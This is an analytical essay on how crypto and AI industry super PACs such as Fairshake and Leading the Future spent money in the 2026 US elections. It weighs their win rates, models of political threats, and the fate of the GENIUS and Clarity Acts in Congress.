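The scoring rules can also improve a group's record. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, White's tracking site generally counts a race as a success if a candidate the industry supported won or a candidate it opposed lost, so a group that opposes one candidate in a crowded primary succeeds if any other candidate wins. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, a state legislator running in Illinois's 2nd district, and had a success when Donna Miller won the primary. The AI network, which shares a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, with Fairshake, had a loss in the same primary because Think Big had supported Jesse Jackson Jr.

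Spending on likely winners also earns their goodwill. A candidate in a safe seat may not need the help but will probably notice it, and may then serve in Congress for decades. The Nation (2026) reported that Protect Progress spent $1.4 million in New York supporting Representative Ritchie Torres, who had cosponsored the House version of the Clarity Act and co-founded the Congressional Crypto Caucus.

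The timing of some payments suggests that winning votes was not the main purpose. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* reports that American Mission spent $252,901 on July 2, 2026, to support Kevin Hern, Oklahoma's Republican Senate candidate, in the general election four months later. Sides and colleagues found that summer advertising had no effect on November results, so the payment makes more sense as a favor to a probable future senator.

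Direct donations can follow the same logic. In the North Carolina Senate race, where the AI super PACs did not spend, AI industry donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to his Republican opponent, Michael Whatley. The donors may have had different reasons, but the industry was certain to have helped whoever won.

Donors can later oppose a candidate they helped elect. Crypto groups helped elect Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024. Two years later they spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his Republican challenger, but Figures won.

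Money spent in safe seats can still affect who holds them if the primary is uncertain. In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to support three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News reported that all three districts were reliably Republican, but that each candidate had primary rivals and outside money could decide the outcome. President Trump had already endorsed two of the three, which reduced the risk of backing a losing candidate.

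White's site has to judge primaries and general elections separately. For general elections, it relies on the Cook Political Report's ratings from late October. White's *Election results* treats races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive and those rated "likely" or "solid" as having a favorite. Primaries held in March or June have no such late ratings, so classifying them takes more judgment.

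### Fairshake's 92 percent

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of the 93 races where it spent money. On November 13, White published her own count, grouped by how safe each race had been. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 percent.

White's groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, while Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93. Late results could explain the difference, or White and Fairshake may count some candidates differently, such as the four favorites White found who won primaries with crypto money behind them and then lost in November. The difference hardly matters, because the win rate is 91 percent by her count and 92 percent by Fairshake's.

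The share of money spent on the winning side matters more than the share of races won. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent supported the losing side. The two measures differ widely in White's figures for all crypto super PACs, which spent $170 million in total. In the general election, the crypto side won 32 of the 39 races with a declared winner (82 percent), but only $23.9 million of the $93.4 million spent on those races (26 percent) went to the winning side.

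Of the industry's 32 wins, 31 were by favorites, on whom it spent an average of about $335,000 each. It spent an average of more than $10 million on each of the other eight races, which were competitive or had the industry backing an underdog, and won one of them.

Crypto groups did better in the primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million, or 64 percent, supported the winning side.

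### Illinois and the successful primaries

Fairshake had its first large defeat in the Illinois primaries of March 2026. It spent $10.3 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for Dick Durbin's Senate seat. It also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary in Chicago.

Besides crypto, at least four other groups spent money against Ford or for his rivals, as the Associated Press reporter Matt Brown (2026) noted in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. A third target, Oliver Gilbert in Florida, also won his primary. All three won in November. Attacking a candidate for an open seat is riskier than supporting a favorite, because if the attack fails, the seat goes to someone with a personal reason to distrust the industry.

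The largest successes were in primaries for seats the party expected to keep. Crypto and AI groups together spent $12.9 million supporting Barry Moore, who won the Republican Senate primary in Alabama, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. Crypto groups also backed Andy Barr, who won the Republican Senate primary in Kentucky, and successful Democratic House candidates in Maryland and Georgia.

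In Texas's 18th district, Protect Progress supported Christian Menefee, a first-term Democrat who defeated Al Green, a longtime representative. By late May it had spent nearly $5 million on the race, far more than any other group, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). The Nation later put its total at $6.5 million, nearly all the outside money in the race.

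The Texas primary is a better example of what such money can do than the defeats of Katie Porter and Alex Bores. Green had almost no outside money supporting him. Menefee might still have won without the advertising, but advertising is most likely to make a difference when it is one-sided and the primary is between two members of the same party.

### Sherrod Brown's return

In 2026 Brown ran against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a special election for the Ohio Senate seat that JD Vance had given up. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop Brown, a record for the industry. They spent little more than a fifth as much on their next most expensive race that cycle. About $40 million went to supporting Husted, roughly what Defend American Jobs had spent supporting Bernie Moreno in 2024. The remaining $24 million went to directly opposing Brown, which the network had avoided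 in its 2024 campaign.

Brown won, and *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) attributed his victory to his focus on affordability. In his statement, *Thank you, Ohio!* (Brown, 2026), he listed Big Tech, insurance companies, drug companies and Wall Street among the interests he had taken on, but not crypto.

Brown's victory does not prove that the crypto-funded advertising had no effect, since Husted might have lost by a wider margin without it. Brown had lost by 3.6 points in 2024, so a four-point shift in the margin was enough to reverse that result, and many Democrats gained much more in 2026.

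But Fairshake's reputation never depended on careful estimates of that kind. In 2024 it said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", and by that standard his return was a plain defeat for Fairshake. White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear the network. They certainly have somewhat less, but few would want to face $64 million of opposition even if they expected to win.

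Fairshake's candidates also lost two of its other three competitive general elections. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite $1.9 million in crypto spending. That sum was small, but he was one of the industry's most useful allies. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, also lost.

The one success was in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent, even though he had spoken positively about crypto. The industry was protecting his opponent, Senator Pete Ricketts, an ally whose seat on the Banking Committee gave him power over crypto legislation.

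Crypto's more partisan funds fared no better in close races. Digital Freedom Fund, which the Winklevoss twins finance, backed losing Republicans in the Iowa and Texas Senate races. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, who complained in 2024 that crypto money went to his opponent, lost again in 2026 with $810,000 in crypto money supporting him.

### The AI network's record

In early March 2026, Republicans backed by Leading the Future won all three House primaries the group had entered in Texas and North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three seats as Republican and the winners' election to Congress as all but guaranteed.

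By early July the network had supported 28 candidates. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jackson, had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). That is a win rate of 96 percent in the decided races, whether or not the defeat of Bores counts as a win.

Measured by dollars spent, the rate was nearly as good. The network had spent $24.7 million by then, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, and only about $1.4 million of it had gone to Jackson.

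The rival Public First network had almost the same win rate but a much worse return on its money. Its side had won 10 of 11 races, or 91 percent, but $13.2 million of the $20.8 million it had spent went to Bores, the one candidate who lost. Only about 37 percent of its spending had therefore gone to races its side won.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's reporting that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The group's largest competitive race was South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

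Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's spending on Graham at $5.2 million, including some for her primary runoff. Reports from the days after the election gave $4.1 million and $4.8 million, probably because they relied on earlier filings. Part of the money came from Building the Future, a new committee in the network that supported candidates who favored data centers.

The network's candidate also lost one of the seats that had looked guaranteed in March. The network had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st district, and she was almost certainly the North Carolina winner Axios meant. In November she lost to Representative Don Davis, the Democrat whom Fairshake's ads had praised for border security in 2024. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules, had spent $612,000 opposing her. Another favorite, Aaron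 Flint, was running in a Montana district that Fox News had described as reliably Republican, but his race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

The network spent $37.6 million on 50 candidates over the cycle. It spent about $7.1 million of that on the races involving Jackson, Graham and Buckhout, which it lost. Its success rate was therefore at most 94 percent by race and 81 percent by dollar, and any further losses would lower both. Without the money spent against Bores, whose defeat put another supporter of AI rules in Congress, the rate by dollar falls to at most 76 percent.

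The table compares the networks. Where a group opposed a candidate, that candidate's defeat counts as a win.

| Network and races | By race | By dollar | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, 2026, its own count | 86 of 93 (92%) | Not given | White |
| Fairshake, 2026, candidate favored | 74 of 74 (100%) | Not given | White |
| Fairshake, 2026, competitive | 10 of 18 (56%) | Not given | White |
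| Fairshake, 2026, White's total | 84 of 92 (91%) | About 50% | White |
| Leading the Future, primaries to early July | 26 of 27 (96%) | At most 94% | Calculated from CNBC and Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future, whole cycle | At most 47 of 50 (94%) | At most 81% | Calculated from Citation Needed and White |
| Public First, primaries to early July | 10 of 11 (91%) | About 37% | Calculated from CNBC and Citation Needed |

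Measured by dollars spent, Leading the Future did better than Fairshake because it risked less. It spent an average of about $500,000 per candidate on the 48 other than Bores and Graham. It copied the part of Fairshake's model that produces friendly members at low cost, and after June it attempted nothing on the scale of Fairshake's Ohio campaign.

### Why the AI network held back

In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He concluded that the groups had realized how far the public had turned against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In Sledge's account, the fight over Bores had pushed the industry out of public view.

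The network spent $24.7 million by early July but only about $13 million over the next four months, when campaigns usually spend the most. Fairshake, by contrast, did more than half of its spending after late July. Leading the Future could have spent more. It had $31 million available in July, Axios reported, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

The 5 percent figure needs updating, though, because Sledge published it before the last days of the campaign. The final share was still low, but the $4.8 million that Stan reports for South Carolina alone is 6 percent of the $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent over the cycle, although some of that $4.8 million went into the runoff.

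There is good evidence that voters were hostile. A Politico poll in May found broad skepticism about both AI and crypto (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *Poll*). On election day, local voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). Merchant is a longtime critic of the technology industry, but the results are a matter of record. The places that held these votes were not typical, since many held them in response to a particular project nearby. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor had also run advertisements against tech companies or data centers, according to a Semafor analysis quoted by Merchant.

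A cautious super PAC would have noticed all this. An association with data centers gave Andrews a nickname for her opponent in South Carolina.

Other facts fit Sledge's explanation less well. The network preferred safe seats from the start. In March, months before the Bores primary, all three of its candidates were running in districts that looked safe. Building the Future was also a strange committee to create if the network wanted to hide from angry voters. It existed to support candidates who favored data centers, began advertising in mid-October, and spent $2.5 million.

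There were also ordinary reasons to stay out of close general elections. In a Senate race where the parties' super PACs spend tens of millions, another $5 million adds little. And races that might decide control of Congress are awkward for a group that needs votes from both parties, as Fairshake's quarrel with Ron Conway showed.

The people closest to the network have said little about its reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman does not run Leading the Future, and he was commenting on results, not strategy, but his admission is notable because OpenAI's president is one of the group's main donors. On the available evidence, public hostility probably strengthened the network's existing preference for safe seats.

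### AI or a Democratic year

Many commentators saw the November results as a verdict on the technology industry. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

But almost everyone who had bet on Republicans lost. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, 2026). Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million trying unsuccessfully to keep Congress Republican (The Fulcrum, *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans*, 2026).

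The swing had causes unrelated to AI. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and voters were worried about the war in Iran, immigration and tariffs, as Michigan Public's *The 2026 midterm general election season is upon us* (2026) reported in September. The change since 2024 was also very large in some places. The Bench's memo *RE: Election Night 2026* (2026) reported that the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas improved on the 2024 result by 25.5 points. The Bench supports Democrats in difficult seats and chose its best examples, but a small fraction of that shift would have been enough for Brown to win.

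Yglesias (2026) writes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that public polls had also understated the Democrats' lead by a little more than four points. Donors who relied on those polls would have thought some seats were closer, or safer for Republicans, than they were.

Crypto was badly exposed to such a swing because, by early November, 73 percent of the money that crypto groups had spent supporting candidates had gone to Republicans. Fairshake sided with the Republican in all four of its competitive general elections. The partisan swing is enough to explain why it lost three of them, whatever voters thought of crypto.

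For AI, one rough way to separate the two explanations is to compare Republicans backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules, with those backed by Leading the Future. If hostility to the AI industry had decided these races, the first group should have done better, but there is little sign that it did. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, the Republican who then lost to Figures in a district redrawn to help Republicans. Meanwhile, Manny Rutinel, a Democrat on Public First's side, unseated a Republican in Colorado.

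This is a weak test, because there were few such races and most voters did not know which candidates each AI group supported. Voters may also have punished Republicans in general for being close to the industry. In Ohio, Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", according to Forward Blue's *The Blue Wave and What Comes Next* (2026), a Democratic newsletter. He presumably thought the phrase would win votes, and it may have. But hostility to AI more likely added to a Democratic victory than caused it, and Public First's statement overstates the issue's effect.

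The swing did much less damage to the cheaper half of the strategy, backing likely winners. All 74 favorites Fairshake backed won their races, as did most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in its primaries. Many of them will enter the new Congress knowing who supported them, whether or not the industries' money helped them win.

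## From election spending to votes in Congress: what the crypto industry gained

Fairshake's donors got only some of the legislation they wanted. The House passed a broad crypto bill in 2024 and another in 2025, each with more than 70 Democratic votes. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, a type of digital token. But in September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the bill the industry wanted most. No Democrat voted for it, although the Fairshake network had about $120 million in its accounts. Fairshake may have made some Democrats more willing to compromise in 2025, but Republican control of Congress and Trump's support for crypto explain more of what the industry gained.

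### How unspent money can change votes

A super PAC can influence members of Congress whom it never attacks. Economists have modeled this as a choice that an official makes under pressure. In a slightly simplified version of the rule in Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, an official gives a group what it wants if

t + (p × r) ≥ m

Here t is the reward for giving in, p is the chance that the group will punish a refusal, r is the damage the punishment would do, and m is the downside of giving in. For a member of Congress, that downside might include angry constituents, a quarrel with party leaders or a guilty conscience.

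Suppose, using invented numbers, that voting with the industry would lower a representative's chance of reelection by 1 percentage point, an attack would lower it by 10, and she expects no reward. If she thinks a vote against the industry carries a 5 percent chance of an attack, the expected loss is half a point, so she votes against it. If she thinks the chance is 15 percent, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so she votes with the industry. Her vote changes even though the fund has spent nothing on her in either case.

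Suppose 100 members face the same choice, and the points each would lose by giving in range evenly from 0 to 2. The fund then defeats one well-known critic, and the others decide they are more likely to be attacked than they had thought. Later it attacks someone else and loses, and they halve their estimate of the damage an attack would do.

| Invented example | Chance of attack | Damage from attack | Expected damage | Members voting with the industry |
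|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 25 of 100 |
| After a visible defeat | 15% | 10 points | 1.5 points | 75 of 100 |
| After a visible failure | 15% | 5 points | 0.75 points | About 38 of 100 |

One successful campaign gains 50 votes because every member sees the same defeat and revises the same estimate. A public failure undoes much of that gain for the same reason, even if members are just as sure that the fund is willing to attack. Friendly advertising can make up for some of the loss. If each member expected a reward worth half a point, about 25 more would vote with the industry.

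### The iceberg theory

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) used this idea to explain why interest groups give so little compared with what they seem to get. Federal sugar policy was worth more than $1 billion to American producers in 1998, but the industry contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle.

They answer that a group can reward a candidate and also threaten to help her opponent. Suppose it gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to her rival if she refuses to cooperate. She has as much reason to support the group as if it had offered her $12,000 and made no threat. If she cooperates, the group keeps the $10,000 and can use it to threaten candidates in other races too.

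Eleven sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that a PAC could then give one candidate. Together they could have threatened each winner of a House seat with $110,000. Across 435 seats, those threats total $48 million, about 40 times what the sugar PACs gave to House candidates. The calculation counts the same reserves hundreds of times, which is reasonable as long as few candidates defy the PACs, because the PACs could not punish many at once.

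Chamon and Kaplan tested other predictions of their theory on House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties tended to favor candidates who won by wide margins, and they rarely gave to both sides in the same race. Fairshake's many small campaigns for safe candidates follow this pattern. But the data predate super PACs and leave out independent expenditures. Chamon and Kaplan also acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. They expected the 2010 court rulings to increase interest groups' influence, though not necessarily their spending, since large groups might get what they wanted through threats alone.

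### Why a fund carries out its threats

In the iceberg theory, a group never has to carry out a threat that works. But Fairshake carried out its threats, spending $40 million in Ohio in 2024. The model by Dal Bó and colleagues explains why doing so could be rational.

In their model, one group pressures a series of officials, who do not know whether it is "tough" and always punishes a refusal, or "weak" and would rather save its money. Punishing an official who has already refused costs money and gains nothing from that official, but if the group lets a refusal pass, the remaining officials learn that it is weak and stop fearing it. A weak group therefore punishes refusals too, provided it has enough officials left to influence.

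In one numerical example with a series of ten officials, each official loses 3 units by giving in, and a punishment does 1.3 units of damage. The first six are certain that the group would punish them if they refused, so it can win each of them over for 1.7 units instead of 3. The threat weakens toward the end of the series, when the group has less reason to protect its reputation. An industry that expects to need Congress for decades is like a group at the start of the series.

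Dal Bó and colleagues also expected such groups to value people with a record of carrying out threats, and to display that record prominently. Leading the Future chose Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, as one of its leaders, which fits this expectation well.

Their model has an important limit when applied to elections, because it assumes that punishment always works. A group can therefore lose its reputation only by failing to punish. But in 2026 the network spent a record amount attacking Sherrod Brown, and he won anyway. After that, the chance of attack in the inequality was still high, though members had reason to lower their estimate of the damage.

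Threats can also influence officials who would not take bribes. Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, modeled policymakers whom interest groups can harass, and concluded that even honest and able leaders might adopt bad policies. Di Tella told ProMarket that he knew good people in government who took no money but still could not deliver good regulation because they had to consider the consequences for themselves and their families. He had in mind smear campaigns and long lawsuits, which are harsher than most election advertising. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, add that punishment makes public office less attractive to capable people, which would not show up in congressional voting records.

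### The votes

The crypto industry's main legislative aim has been a "market structure" law, which would set out which agency oversees which tokens and trading platforms. The House first passed such a bill, the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), in May 2024. It would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over much of the market. The Senate, where Brown chaired the Banking Committee, never voted on it.

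The GENIUS Act covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The bill nearly failed on May 8, 2025, when the Senate voted 48 to 49 on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats who had been negotiating over the bill had withheld their support. Negotiators then changed the text, and the Senate passed it in June with 18 Democratic votes. The House passed it on July 17, and Trump signed it the next day.

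The House also passed the Clarity Act on July 17, 2025, but the Senate Banking Committee did not approve it until May 14, 2026, when it voted 15 to 9 in favor, as Moore reported. The committee had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, so at least two Democrats must have voted for it.

On September 15, the bill failed in the full Senate, 11 votes short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) gives the count as 49 to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed. Even with those four Republicans, the bill would have needed seven Democrats. The Democrats who had approved it in committee evidently either thought it good enough to keep negotiating over but not to pass, or changed their minds.

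The table gives votes for and against by party. Democrats include independents who sit with them in the Senate.

| Date | Bill and chamber | Result | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2024 | FIT21, House | Passed, 279–136 | 208–3 | 71–133 |
| June 17, 2025 | GENIUS Act, Senate | Passed, 68–30 | 50–2 | 18–28 |
| July 17, 2025 | Clarity Act, House | Passed, 294–134 | 216–0 | 78–134 |
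| July 17, 2025 | GENIUS Act, House | Passed, 308–122 | 206–12 | 102–110 |
| May 14, 2026 | Clarity Act, Senate Banking Committee | Approved, 15–9 | At most 13 in favor | At least 2 in favor |
| September 15, 2026 | Clarity Act, Senate | Blocked, 49–50 (60 needed) | 49–4 | 0–46 |

### Did votes follow the spending?

The House voted on crypto market structure both before and after Fairshake's most famous campaign, the one against Brown. In May 2024, 35 percent of the Democrats who voted supported FIT21, and in July 2025, 37 percent supported the Clarity Act. If Brown's defeat had frightened many House Democrats into changing sides, the increase should have been larger than two points.

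The comparison has several weaknesses. Fairshake had already announced its fund and advertised against Katie Porter before the FIT21 vote, so some of the 71 Democrats may have voted under its influence. By 2025, Trump and his family had their own crypto businesses, which made it politically riskier for a Democrat to vote with the industry. A stronger threat from Fairshake could have offset that risk and left the number of Democratic votes about the same. The two bills also differed, and an election had changed the House's membership. The vote counts make it unlikely that many Democrats simply gave in, but a smaller effect is possible.

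The GENIUS Act is the best evidence for Fairshake's influence. It passed the Senate seven months after Brown's defeat, which politicians of both parties were then attributing to crypto money, and 18 Democrats supported it, eight more than it needed to reach 60 votes. However, Democrats had blocked the bill only weeks earlier, when Fairshake posed the same threat, and its text was changed before they supported it. The threat may have kept Democrats negotiating, but the concessions probably persuaded them to vote yes. Some also had their own reasons to want rules for stablecoins, which people were already using without any.

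Fairshake could also affect votes by changing who sat in Congress. In Ohio it helped replace Brown, a critic who had held up crypto bills as a committee chairman, with Bernie Moreno. This mattered less than the industry's boasts suggest. Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, so even if Brown had kept his seat, they would have controlled the chamber and its committees, and Tim Scott would have replaced him as chairman. One senator's vote would not have changed the result of any Senate vote in the table.

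Brown is often cited as a politician whom the money changed, because he spoke more gently about crypto during his 2026 campaign. He told the *New York Times* "I've not moderated", according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026), and said he was only acknowledging crypto's role in the economy. Mike Rogers of Michigan is a clearer example, because he dropped his hostility to Bitcoin before his 2024 Senate race. If he did so to attract the industry's money, its fund influenced him without paying him anything. But neither man was in Congress when it voted on these bills.

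The size of the fund did not predict the result either. Moore reported that Fairshake and its affiliates had $170.4 million on hand at the end of March 2026, six weeks before the Clarity Act passed in committee. They had $120.4 million according to filings published five days after the bill failed in the Senate. The industry lost its most important vote seven weeks before an election, even though it had far more money than most members of Congress could raise.

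### The problem of members who already agree

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of Fairshake's money on votes in Congress. The network chooses candidates who already agree with it, which creates what social scientists call a selection problem. A researcher could easily show that members whom the network supported vote for crypto bills more often than others do, but that would prove little about whether the money influenced their votes.

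In 2025, crypto super PACs spent $1.67 million supporting Randy Fine and more than $500,000 supporting Jimmy Patronis, Republicans who won special elections in Florida. Both then voted for the GENIUS and Clarity Acts, which White called an immediate return on the investment. But about 95 percent of House Republicans who voted on the GENIUS Act supported it, and all who voted on the Clarity Act did, so almost any Republican from those two districts would have voted the same way.

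The same problem arises in Democratic primaries. Crypto groups spent $1 million supporting James Walkinshaw in a 2025 special election in Virginia to replace a critic of Trump's crypto dealings who had died in office. White notes that Walkinshaw had already praised crypto on his website. The money may have helped him defeat candidates less friendly to crypto, which would change votes in Congress without changing any member's position. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to estimate whether he would have won without the money.

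The Fairshake network's largest investments in Democrats in 2024 supported Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego in close Senate races. Both voted for the GENIUS Act in 2025, but Raw Story reports that they voted against the Clarity Act. Fairshake's support was not enough to make them break with a united party on that bill. Two senators are too few to support a general conclusion about whether such spending wins votes.

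Chamon and Kaplan report that many studies of ordinary campaign contributions find no statistically significant effect on votes, though some find one for particular industries. They also explain that such studies could miss the effect of a threat, because a member who gives in out of fear receives no money and is counted as someone the industry never paid. If Fairshake had frightened every undecided Democrat, a comparison of members it supported with members it ignored might show no difference in how they voted.

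A better study would compare members of Congress who were up for reelection with similar members whom the network could not easily punish. Representatives who have announced their retirement have little to fear from an election fund, and senators with five years left in their terms have less to fear than those facing voters soon. If the members up for reelection supported crypto bills more often, that would be evidence that the threat worked. The comparison would still need care, because members facing an election also worry about voters and other donors.

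### Trump, Republican control and ordinary lobbying

Some of the industry's largest gains came without a vote on a crypto bill. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued crypto companies aggressively. This changed radically under Trump, whose SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). In February 2025, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, Fairshake's largest donor.

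Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor and critic of corporate money in politics, lists other benefits in *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections*. Bank regulators conditionally approved national charters for five crypto firms, and Trump pardoned the founders of the exchanges BitMEX and Binance, who had pleaded guilty to violating anti-money-laundering rules. She presents all this as the return on the industry's election spending.

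Fairshake deserves little of the credit for these decisions, because it stayed out of the 2024 presidential race. White counted $74 million in gifts from crypto companies and executives to Trump's political committees by early 2026. Trump also had his own financial reason to favor the industry, having issued a token called $TRUMP just before he took office. According to Torres-Spelliscy, it was still worth more than $1 billion after losing 88 percent of its peak value.

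Republican control of Congress was probably the main reason for the industry's legislative success. Republican leaders chose which bills reached the floor, and almost all Republican members voted for those bills. Fairshake helped a few of those members win, but most would have held their seats and supported the bills without it.

Crypto executives also gave directly to the members of Congress who handled the industry's bills. White found $543,000 in such donations to French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, and $311,600 to Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democratic negotiator in the Senate. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews many more channels of influence, including lobbying, charitable gifts, political connections and public advocacy. When companies use several of these at once, a vote in their favor is weak evidence that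 any one of them worked.

According to White, Warner had been a dependable vote for crypto bills. But no Democrat, including Warner, voted for the Clarity Act in September 2026. His case suggests that direct gifts had the same limits as Fairshake's advertising.

### Why the Clarity Act failed

The Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages, would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, giving most of it to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Critics told NPR that the industry wanted the weaker regulator to escape scrutiny. Industry executives denied this. Ryan VanGrack, a vice chair of Coinbase, argued that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, and that people who hated crypto should want it regulated too.

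Democrats had another reason to refuse, because the bill would have written into law an approach that the next Democratic president could otherwise reverse, as the SEC had reversed its own approach under Trump. According to Moore, they also objected to the Trump family's crypto ventures. A vote for the bill could look like a vote to enrich the president, which few Democrats would want to defend shortly before a midterm election.

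Banks also opposed parts of the bill. They fought the crypto industry over stablecoin "yields", payments to holders that resemble interest and could draw deposits out of banks. PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) described this as a central dispute on the eve of the vote. Banks have their own money and lobbyists, and branches in every state, so a senator who feared Fairshake also had to consider the risk of opposing the banks.

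All this increased the harm from giving in, the m in the inequality. Democratic unity also made each senator less likely to suffer for refusing. With $120 million, Fairshake could afford three campaigns as large as its 2024 effort in Ohio. If only five Democrats had opposed the bill, each would have had good reason to expect an attack. Since 46 did, the average risk was about one in fifteen, and most were not up for reelection that year, including Slotkin and Gallego, who will not face voters until 2030.

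Chamon and Kaplan's theory also suggests why threats worked better earlier. They assume an interest group can influence candidates only on "pliable" issues, on which candidates can change position. Candidates cannot credibly promise to switch on issues that define a party, so neither money nor threats will move them. Crypto was fairly pliable for Democrats in 2024, but by September 2026 Trump had made it a test of party loyalty.

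The tobacco industry went through a similar change in the 1990s. Its PACs divided their money almost equally between the parties in 1990, but the Democrats' share had fallen to 21 percent by 1998, after many of them had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. Crypto donors moved in the same direction. After the Clarity vote, Tyler Winklevoss wrote that there was "a lesson" in the lack of Democratic votes, and Brad Garlinghouse, Ripple's chief executive, called the Democrats "the anti-crypto army", according to Raw Story. If the industry treats all Democrats as enemies, though, they have less reason to cooperate, because they will expect to be attacked whatever they do.

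Fairshake's response to the vote had the same weakness. Six days later it confirmed a new $30 million campaign against Brown in Ohio. He was not in the Senate and had not voted on the bill, so Fairshake was not punishing anyone who had refused the industry's request. The network entered four competitive general elections that autumn, but none of its targets in those races was a senator who had voted no. It may simply have considered Ohio its best chance to keep a critic out of the Senate, but opposing senators who had voted no would have done more to protect its reputation for punishing refusals.

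The bill's supporters kept pushing for it after the election. In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a retiring Wyoming Republican, was still arguing that it answered a Democratic objection about tokens (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). By December 1, attention had moved to 2027. EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reported that two House Democrats, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, saw a possible new version as a basis for bipartisan cooperation. Democrats will control both chambers by then, so the industry will need their leaders' consent even to bring a bill to a vote.

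## What the AI industry sought from Congress and what it obtained

The crypto industry got one of the two main laws it wanted, while the AI industry got none. Leading the Future seeks a single national framework to replace differing state AI laws, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026. The proposals in Congress had also moved away from Leading the Future's position. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the main bills of late 2026 would leave the strictest state laws in force. The White House gave the industry more help than Congress did, and had sided with it before Leading the Future existed.

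### One national framework

Leading the Future's leaders describe their aim in much the same words. Zac Moffatt told Fox News the group supports candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Josh Vlasto told Axios those candidates would pass a "strong and smart" framework that creates jobs for American workers. When the network began a $10 million campaign to press Congress for such a law, Nathan Leamer of its nonprofit, Build American AI, cited public demand for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

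The network's leaders are clear that a national framework should override state laws but vague about the federal rules that would take their place.

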